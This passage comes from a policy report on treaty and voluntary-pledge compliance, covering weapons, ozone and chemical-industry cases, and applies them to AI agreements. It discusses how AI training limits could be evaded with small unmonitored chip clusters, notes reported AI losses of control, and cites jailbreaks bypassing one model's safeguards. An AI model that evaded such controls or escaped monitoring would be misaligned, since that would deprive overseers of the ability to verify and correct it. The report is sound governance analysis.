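A Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out in the data, not how large it is. A treaty that cut a harm by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, would have a Z of 4, a clear success. One that cut a harm by 30%, with a standard error of 20 points, would have a Z of only 1.5, although the best estimate of its effect is 15 times as large. Trade researchers can make precise estimates because they can compare thousands of pairs of countries over many years, whereas researchers who study weapons programmes have only a handful of cases.

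The evidence on security treaties is also thin. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, was about health and did not include security among its example policy areas. Poirier and Hoffman accept that many treaties outside trade and finance may lack rigorous studies, so the absence of a measured effect doesn't show that the treaties failed.

Countries that ratified the Convention Against Torture appeared to become more abusive over time than those that did not. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, argued that the organisations rating countries' human rights records had become stricter, which hid real improvements. After correcting for this, Fariss found that countries that had ratified human rights treaties respected human rights more than those that had not.

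The finding on enforcement is only a correlation. States decide whether a treaty includes penalties, and they may accept them mainly where they already intend to comply. This selection could also explain why the study found the largest effects when measuring from the date of signing, smaller effects from ratification, and none from the date a treaty took legal force. Hoffman and Poirier suggest that negotiating and signing change behaviour by bringing officials together and attracting public attention. But states may also sign after they have begun to change, as many members of the International Monetary Fund did.

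### Four treaties compared

Individual treaties show more about how compliance succeeds or fails.

| Treaty | Main promise | Checks | Who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force 1975 | Never develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons | No inspections | Soviet Union |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997 | Give up chemical weapons and destroy existing stocks | Declarations and inspections | Syria and, according to several governments, Russia |
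| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force 1970 | States without nuclear weapons will not acquire them | Inspections of nuclear material | Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran |
| Montreal Protocol, in force 1989 | Phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | States' own reports, plus scientists' measurements of the air | Factories in eastern China |

### Biological and chemical weapons

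The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and was partly hidden within a civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but the convention gave it no right to inspect. It could only have complained to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and Russia's president acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

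Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheating and expose commercial and military secrets. Both objections also apply to AI. Vaccine and weapons laboratories can use much of the same equipment, just as one data centre can serve customers or train a dangerous model.

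The Biological Weapons Convention established a rule that no government now openly rejects, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that it already provides a legal basis for requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. But it is hard to credit the convention with American compliance, since the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed.

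The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all of them. The United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Compliance with the timetable was poor, but members did eventually destroy their declared stockpiles. The treaty was not the only reason, because the US Congress had ordered the destruction of most American stocks in 1985.

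Syria shows the limits of inspections based on declarations. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But its declaration was incomplete, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW found its forces responsible for another sarin attack in 2017. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which was a mild penalty. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been part of the programme, far more than Syria had declared.

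The case against Russia is less formally settled. OPCW tests confirmed that someone had used a nerve agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal in 2018 and the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020, but the organisation did not say who was responsible. Britain, the United States and other governments concluded that Russia was.

The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Such a right deters nobody if governments find it too provocative to use, and the United States and China might be equally reluctant to demand entry to each other's data centres.

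### Nuclear weapons

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, four countries had them then, and five more have them now. South Africa also built a few but dismantled them before it joined the NPT. Dozens of other countries have the money and skills to build a bomb but have not.

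The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members are not diverting nuclear material from civilian use. As *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes, the agency can inspect facilities but must refer violations to the Security Council. Its inspectors were good at checking what states declared but worse at finding sites that states had hidden. In 1992 they found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its records. But Iraq's secret programme came to light only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, and an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's undeclared facilities in 2002. After Iraq, the IAEA gained broader powers of access, but only in states that agree to them.

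Statistical studies disagree about how much the NPT achieved. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites a count of 13 studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The best study the CSIS paper reviews, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared members with non-members that were otherwise similar, including in how likely they were to join. It estimated that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members.

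If that comparison is right, membership cut the risk by more than four-fifths. But many members probably never wanted nuclear weapons, and researchers cannot fully match countries on their intentions because a government that wants a bomb has every reason to hide it. CSIS also says the treaty could matter a great deal when a country's new leaders want a bomb after their predecessors have joined. Expelling the inspectors would alert every rival at once. North Korea expelled its inspectors, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It had broken the treaty before it left, but other countries had some warning.

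A good track record can also help a treaty last. Kaplow argues in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* (2022) that states comply with the nonproliferation regime only as long as others do, and that the regime's track record reduces their doubts about one another. An AI treaty would start without a track record, when its parties would have the most reason to doubt each other.

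### The return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol is the strongest case of the four. It has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. Developing countries had extra time to switch to other chemicals, and richer members paid into a fund that helped them do so. Members also agreed not to trade in the banned chemicals with non-members. They first promised to halve production of the main chemicals, then tightened this to a full phase-out as substitutes improved.

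One of these chemicals, CFC-11, went mainly into foam insulation. The protocol banned production worldwide by 2010. In 2018, scientists reported that global emissions were rising again. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case* reports that within months, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, confirmed illegal production through undercover visits to Chinese factories. A later study attributed about half of the global rise to eastern China.

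Scientists traced the source with instruments in South Korea and Japan that constantly sample air, including air blown from China. They combined the readings with a computer model of how winds carry chemicals, and worked back to where the emissions came from and how large they were. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, estimated these amounts:

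| Period | CFC-11 emissions from eastern China, tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 7,200 |
| 2014–2017 | about 15,000 |
| 2019 | 5,000 |

Old foam also leaks CFC-11, so the rise in emissions alone did not prove that anyone was making more. But emissions of two chemicals associated with CFC-11 production had also been higher than expected. They fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that factories stopped production first and that leaks from new foam declined later.

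The emissions had begun to rise in 2013, so the cheating continued for about five years before scientists announced it. A government crackdown then ended most of it within about a year. Outside scientists found the problem after the treaty's own reporting system had missed it, and the Chinese government had both the power to close the factories and a reputation to protect. These conditions may explain why transparency worked here but did not help the average treaty in Hoffman's study.

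Park and colleagues estimate that eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, most of which has not yet leaked out. That is more than 20 times what the region emitted in 2019. They still expect no substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer. Nobody has fully explained the other half of the global rise, partly because monitoring stations cover only some regions.

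### What carries over to AI

AI training is hard to detect, which makes it more like biological weapons than CFCs. Anyone can sample the air for CFCs, but training a model leaves no such trace. A large data centre is visible from space and uses a great deal of electricity, but it looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or running an old one.

Governments could track advanced AI chips much as they track uranium, because only a few companies make the chips and the machines needed to produce them. Tracking chips becomes less effective once a developer has trained a model, because running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

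Cheap substitutes for CFCs made it affordable to comply with the Montreal Protocol. Companies that gave up CFCs could still sell refrigerators, but a company that gives up training stronger models has nothing equally valuable to sell. It could limit its losses by selling its existing models, but a rival that cheated would soon have a better product. A treaty that limited training would therefore need stronger enforcement than the Montreal Protocol did.

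Of the methods older treaties used, penalties for countries that stay out may transfer best to AI. Schwab, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the Montreal Protocol's trade measures as a model and suggests making access to markets depend on compliance. Members that controlled the chip supply could refuse to sell chips to countries that didn't join. They could also reward countries for joining. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* points out that the NPT gave countries access to nuclear power in exchange for forgoing weapons.

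### What inspectors could check

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The ban is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the limit, and California's SB 53 applies only above 10²⁶. People could keep using existing models.

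Under the plan, nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their top speed, perform roughly 8 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At that rate, they would take about four years to reach the amount of computation at which training is banned, but only two weeks to reach the lower threshold, above which training needs approval. Someone could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily with a small unmonitored group of chips. A thousand such groups working together could in theory reach the banned amount in under two days. Slow connections between them would make this much harder in practice, but methods for spreading training across many sites are improving.

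*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier report from the same institute, assessed the available tools on the assumption that a well-resourced government was trying to cheat.

| What a party wants to know | How it could check | How ready the method was in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips still in place? | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Usable at once, given access |
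| Where are the chips, without a visit? | Chips prove their location by how fast they answer distant servers | Needed new or modified chips that resist tampering |
| Is a known data centre training a large model? | Account for chip time, rerun samples of the work, or limit the data links between groups of chips | Difficult; limiting links needed only minor changes to existing technology |
| Did testers receive the real model? | Secure hardware confirms that the tested and deployed versions match | Basic versions close, but perhaps not secure against states |

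Limiting the data links between chips could restrict AI training without inspectors having to see what each chip is doing. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while the text going in and out when a model answers users takes up little capacity. Inspectors could let a group of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but allow very little data to leave the group. The group could still serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would not need to read the company's code, which would partly address the fear of exposing secrets that helped prevent inspections for biological weapons.

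Undeclared chips are a harder problem, as undeclared sites were in Iraq and Syria. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, an approach that works better for future chips than for those already sold. To find chips already sold, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Outsiders and defectors exposed many of the worst breaches of the older treaties, so protecting whistleblowers may be as useful as some of the hardware.

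Research is the hardest activity to check. As algorithms improve, developers can train stronger models within a fixed limit on computation. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban some AI research, and would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. But a few researchers can test an idea on a small number of chips, so this part of the treaty would be about as hard to verify as the Biological Weapons Convention. Counting chips also wouldn't show whether a company had tested a model properly or kept its agents contained.

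Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty, and that new ways of developing AI could undermine it. But Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the preparations that cannot wait for a treaty, because inspectors can check a country's declaration only if they have a reliable record of how many chips it should have.

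## What voluntary pledges achieved in the chemical industry

The best evidence on whether voluntary pledges change companies' conduct comes from American chemical plants. Since 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required plants above a certain size to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release every year. Companies estimate these figures themselves, but they have to report them whether or not they have signed a pledge. Researchers can therefore compare signatories with non-signatories before and after a pledge. Nobody has made this comparison for the White House commitments.

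Suppose signatories' releases fall from 100 to 70 units after they sign, while non-signatories' releases fall from 100 to 80 over the same years. The general trend accounts for 20 units of the signatories' 30-unit drop, and the pledge might explain the other 10. The selection effect could account for some of those 10, and researchers who correct for it in different ways don't always get the same answer.

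### Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

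The code contained over 100 management practices but let companies choose their own targets. For example, it required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment that no outsider had to check, and in its first decade the association never expelled a member for falling short of the code. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Most AI safety frameworks leave companies similar discretion.

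*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by King and Lenox, was the first large study of the results. It covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size and type. By this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. The gap was statistically significant in their basic model but not when they used fixed effects, a method that in practice relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

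King and Lenox also found that before 1990, the association's members had cut their total releases about as fast as other companies. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. This doesn't prove that Responsible Care was useless, because King and Lenox suggest that it may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it, in which case some of the non-members' progress was an effect of the programme.

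Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equal to between three and four years of average progress.

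To correct for selection, they looked for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. The method assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread from one plant to the other, which is debatable when the same company owns both.

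The size of the increase is also uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the paper that covered fewer plants, estimates the effect on pollution per employee at between a 2% cut and a 12% rise. Neither version supports the claim that membership reduced pollution much.

### Free riding

Every chemical company gains if the public trusts the industry, so a company can free ride by letting others earn that trust. If outsiders can't tell careful members from careless ones, the careless ones get the same credit for doing less.

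King and Lenox found that companies whose plants were dirty for their line of business were more likely to join. So were large companies and those with well-known names, which the researchers identified by asking business students which names they recognised. A famous company such as Du Pont had so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that it could gain from doing more than its share. A dirty company had more to gain from being able to cite its membership, after an accident, as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. That protection gave it less reason to clean up, which might explain why members' pollution rose relative to other companies'.

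Free riding is especially hard to prevent when companies share a reputation. If a fishing village takes too many fish, everyone in it catches less, and publicity can't hide the loss. A chemical company's pollution hurts its competitors mainly by damaging the industry's image, so their trade association can help them by improving that image without reducing the pollution.

### Accidents

Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still have saved $180 million a year.

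The same programme could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff. Companies that already want to avoid accidents can use good advice from their peers without being forced to, but cutting routine pollution often costs a company more than it saves.

The benefit may not have lasted. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found no significant difference in accidents between members and non-members in data from 1995 to 2010. Either the programme had stopped helping or the rest of the industry had caught up.

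### Outside certification

In 1998 campaigners asked member plants for information that the code required them to share, and only 25% were willing and able to provide it. In 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to complete a first round of certification by the end of 2007.

Third-party certification should have made free riding harder, but studies have found no clear improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over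 the same years.

One likely reason is that companies could pass an audit without reaching any particular level of emissions. They only had to show that they had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, as Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in an early draft of the emissions study. The code also added less to legal requirements over time. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities it had originally required, up from 13% in 1988, so even an auditor who enforced the code perfectly would mostly have been enforcing existing law.

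Other evidence suggests that certification can work. The same draft cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, the international standard on which the chemical industry modelled its certification. Both found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. But the plants in those studies chose to seek certification, while Responsible Care imposed it on every member, including the reluctant ones.

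### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their combined releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Participants chose their own goals and faced no penalty for missing them or dropping out. Their main reward was good publicity.

The programme succeeded by its own terms. The EPA (1999) reports in its final record that nearly 1,300 companies joined. They were only 13% of those eligible but accounted for more than 60% of the releases. The country met the first target on time and the second a year early. Of the 779 companies whose pledges the EPA could measure against 1988, 593 (76%) kept them.

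It is much less clear how much of this the programme caused. *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that about 40% of the cuts reported up to 1992 had come before the programme began, and that about 26% came from companies that never joined. The Montreal Protocol was also forcing companies to give up two of the 17 chemicals, though releases of the other 15 fell by half as well.

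Participants cut their releases by 64% between 1988 and 1995, and non-participants by 40%. That looks like a large effect until one compares how fast each group was already improving. The EPA's totals imply these average yearly cuts:

| | 1988–1990, before the programme | 1990–1995, during it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10.8% | 14.6% | +3.8 points |
| Non-participants | 3.6% | 8.5% | +4.9 points |

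Participants were already ahead before they were asked to sign, and non-participants sped up slightly more afterwards. This comparison is crude because it ignores differences in size, industry and output, but it shows why researchers disagree about the programme.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies from 1991 to 1993. After correcting for selection, they found that participation significantly reduced releases. It also lowered companies' current return on investment, which suggests that they did more than take credit for improvements that cost them nothing. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied 19 industry groups from 1991 to 1995 and attributed the decline in releases to a trend independent of the program.

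The studies cover different industries and years, but the main dispute is over that trend. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, Innes and Sam (2008) report Vidovic and Khanna's argument that the earlier result disappears once the model includes time effects, which account for changes that affect all companies in a given year. Releases were falling anyway as more companies joined the programme, so a model without time effects can easily make the decline look like a result of participation.

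Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, examined 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined the EPA's 33/50 program. They found that plants that made their own commitment did no better at cutting pollution than those that didn't. The EPA counted a company as a participant if even one of its plants took part, so plants could free ride on others with the same owner. But *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participants' releases fell faster than non-participants', though the effect was weaker when measured by company.

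The strongest evidence in the programme's favour comes from comparing chemicals instead of companies. From 1988 to 1990, releases of the 17 target chemicals fell by 15% and those of other reported chemicals by 14%. Over the next five years, the target chemicals fell by 47% and the others by 25%. Excluding the two covered by the Montreal Protocol, the target chemicals still fell by 40%. New air pollution rules probably explain some of this. The EPA had also written to thousands of companies that never signed up, and they too may have worried about releasing chemicals on a public priority list. If so, the programme reduced pollution even though signing up made little difference, and comparing signatories with non-signatories would miss most of the benefit.

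Even on a favourable reading, the gains from voluntary programmes are limited. A 2007 review in Resources magazine of programmes in several countries found effects ranging from zero to 28%. The 33/50 programme had the largest effect, and most energy programmes were near 5%. The review concluded that voluntary programmes are hard to recommend to governments that want major changes in behaviour. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine earlier studies and also found disappointing results. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) links these results partly to weak goals.

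### What carries over to AI

AI companies have a similar incentive to free ride. They share a reputation much as chemical companies did, and one company's disaster could bring strict regulation on all of them. A company that signs a safety pledge gets some of the credit at once, even if it never publishes the framework it promised, as with Mistral after the Seoul summit. The finding that the worst performers are the most eager to join may not apply to AI, since the early signatories of the White House commitments seem to have been among the more careful developers.

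The evidence on certification gives reason to worry about Illinois's planned audits of AI developers. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its models and that staff follow it, even if the models remain dangerous.

Nuclear power may be a closer match for AI than chemicals, because it involves few companies and rare but serious accidents. King and Lenox cite research crediting the American industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. A government regulator backed the institute, which twice gave the regulator its assessment of a company. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes need such outside pressure and impartial checks on compliance. But regulation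 also shielded nuclear companies from much of the competition that AI companies face, so they lost less by being careful.

The method of these studies will be much harder to apply to AI, because there are only a few leading developers and most have signed the same pledges. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that researchers have no good comparison group when nearly every company in an industry joins at about the same time.

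AI also has no equivalent of the toxic release figures. Factories pollute every day, while the worst AI accidents may happen once or never. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of a serious accident in a given year. Without a pledge, one would expect five accidents in a decade. If a pledge halved the risk, the expected number would fall to two or three, and that difference could easily be luck. Even for the chemical industry, which has thousands of plants to study, two methods gave estimates of prevented accidents that differed more than fourfold.

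Near misses, such as the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to California, would be easier to study because they are more common. If every developer had to report such events under one definition, researchers could begin to track whether they became rarer after a pledge. Researchers would have to allow for differences in monitoring, since a company that watches its agents closely will find more losses of control than one that doesn't. King and Lenox similarly worried that members in the chemical data might look dirtier only because they reported emissions more carefully.

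## How the level of compliance changes the risk

Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories published a safety framework, a compliance rate of 60%. If 60% of developers comply, the total risk could fall by two-thirds or end up higher than before, depending on which developers comply and how the others respond.

### A worked example

Suppose that five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. This and the other numbers in the example are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates for real companies. Each developer has a 98% chance of getting through the year safely, so the chance that all five do is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. The total risk is the remaining 9.6%. In general, if the developers' risks are p₁ to pₙ:

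total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Now suppose that three of the five sign a safety pledge, keep it fully and cut their own risk to 0.4%.

| What happens | Risk at each of the three signatories | Risk at each of the other two | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody signs | 2% | 2% | 9.6% |
| Three comply and the others carry on as before | 0.4% | 2% | 5.1% |
| Three comply and some business moves to the others | 0.4% | 3% | 7.0% |
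| Three comply and much business moves to the others | 0.4% | 5% | 10.8% |
| Three comply and the others copy some of their safeguards | 0.4% | 1% | 3.2% |
| All five comply | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Leakage, the movement of risky activity to developers who don't comply, causes the worst result. Customers, investors and staff who leave a cautious developer help its rivals build stronger models sooner. If that raises the rivals' risk to 5%, the pledge makes the world more dangerous even though every signatory keeps it. Leakage cancels the pledge's whole benefit once the rivals' risk reaches about 4.4%, more than double its starting level. At 3%, leakage already cancels over two-fifths of the benefit.

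Leakage is probably greater when a promise demands more. Few customers would leave a company because it publishes its test results, but many would leave one that stopped releasing better models for a year. The promises that could reduce risk most are therefore also the most prone to leakage. The Montreal Protocol limited leakage by restricting trade with non-members.

A pledge can also make companies that haven't signed it safer. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky argued that a leading company can develop safeguards cheap enough for its competitors to adopt. Anthropic believes this happened with its classifiers against weapons misuse.

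The risk also depends on which developers comply. Suppose that one careless developer has a 6% risk and the other four have 1% each, for a total of 9.7%, and that complying still cuts a developer's risk by four-fifths. The total falls to 7.5% if three of the careful developers comply, but to 3.6% if the careless one and two careful ones do. The selection effect makes the first outcome more likely, because developers that are already careful have the least to lose by signing.

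### Three shapes of risk

The formula assumes that the developers' accidents are independent, meaning that a disaster at one doesn't change the chance of a disaster at another. When these independent risks are small, the total risk is almost their sum. Accidents inside a company's own training runs may be like this. Each developer that becomes more careful lowers the total risk, as long as the others don't become more careless.

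For other dangers, the total risk is close to that posed by the least careful developer. A terrorist who wants help making a weapon needs only one model that will give it, and will look for the one with the poorest safeguards. The same can be true of accidents if all developers use similar methods and share an undiscovered flaw that only the most careful would catch.

A third possibility is that safeguards achieve almost nothing until compliance reaches a threshold. Security that stops criminals from stealing model weights may barely slow a determined government. If the danger comes from governments, a company that has done 60% of the necessary work may be about as exposed as one that has done none.

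The table applies these three shapes to two kinds of 60% compliance, using the assumed numbers from the first example. In the first kind, three developers do everything they promised and two do nothing. In the second, all five do 60% of what they promised, which would cut each developer's risk from 2% to 1.04% if partial safeguards reduced risk proportionally.

| Shape of risk | Total with no compliance | Three comply fully, two not at all | All five go 60% of the way |
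|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 9.6% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Weakest link | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Threshold | 9.6% | 5.1% | 9.6% |

How compliance is spread makes no difference to an additive risk. Against a weakest-link risk, modest rules that everyone follows do better than excellent conduct by a few, while the reverse is true for a threshold risk. An average compliance score, such as the 53% for the White House commitments, doesn't show how compliance is spread. AI risk is presumably a mixture of all three types, in unknown proportions.

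### Buying time

Compliance by the leading developers can still help against a weakest-link risk, because the least careful developer may need time to catch up. If a leading developer has a dangerous ability today and the first careless developer will have it in four months, the leader's restraint delays public access by up to four months.

The gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of the delay. Developers keep the weights of closed models private, but anyone can download an open-weight model and strip its safeguards, and its developer can't recall it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each major open-weight model's benchmark score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was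 177 days behind.

For a particular ability, the gap on the day the open model came out is more relevant, because that is when the wait for an open model with that ability ended. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind at release, while several earlier flagship models were between 71 and 130 days behind.

Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The gap was longer for cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyber work, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

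Raschka's two leaders show why the effect of restraint depends heavily on the least compliant developer. If Amazon withheld models like Ergo, that would gain no time, because a stronger Chinese model is already available. If every Chinese developer held back instead, and nobody else had a better model than Ergo, the gap would roughly double to six months.

These are only estimates of how much time restraint can gain. A benchmark score is an imperfect measure of danger, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true lag would then be longer, and a company that warned defenders early would have more time than the public dates suggest.

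One leader has already gained time this way. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an Anthropic post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). Within five months, anyone could get similar abilities from GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

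Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a rival look careless, but Barry's ranking supports the company's claim that GLM-5.3 is strong. Its developer, Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments but never published the framework it promised. Five months was enough to find many flaws, but attackers can still exploit them until someone fixes them. The same head start might help less against biological weapons, since defenders can often patch software in days but may need much longer to develop and distribute a vaccine.

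### A race without pledges

The worked example takes each developer's risk as given. Formal models of AI races try to explain why developers choose the risks they do.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability equal to the winner's own s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

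The teams also differ from a single cautious developer in how much they mind losing. The model represents this as enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

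The formulas give these risks when µ is 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The percentages are much too stylised to be forecasts, but the pattern is informative. More rivals and more hostility make disaster more likely in the model. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so it takes few precautions if a rival is close behind. Many AI pledges ask companies to publish what their systems can do, which can be harmful under the model's assumptions. The model leaves out the benefits of publication, such as warning the public or letting outsiders check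 a company's safeguards.

Armstrong and colleagues don't analyse a safety pledge by one team, but one is easy to add to their race between two teams with µ and e both at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities. Without a pledge, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team binds itself to complete safety and the other believes it, the second team can win at a higher safety level. Its best choice is about 0.82, which maximises s(1 − s²/2), its safety level multiplied by its chance of winning. The risk of disaster then falls to about 12%.

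The team that made the pledge gains too, because its chance of building a successful AI rises from 25% to 33%. But if the rival doesn't believe the pledge and stays at 0.5, the risk falls only to 44%. Half of the teams comply in both cases, but most of the benefit comes from the rival's response, which is a strong argument for verification.

### A race with punishment

A company that has signed a pledge can still break it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when others can punish a company that does.

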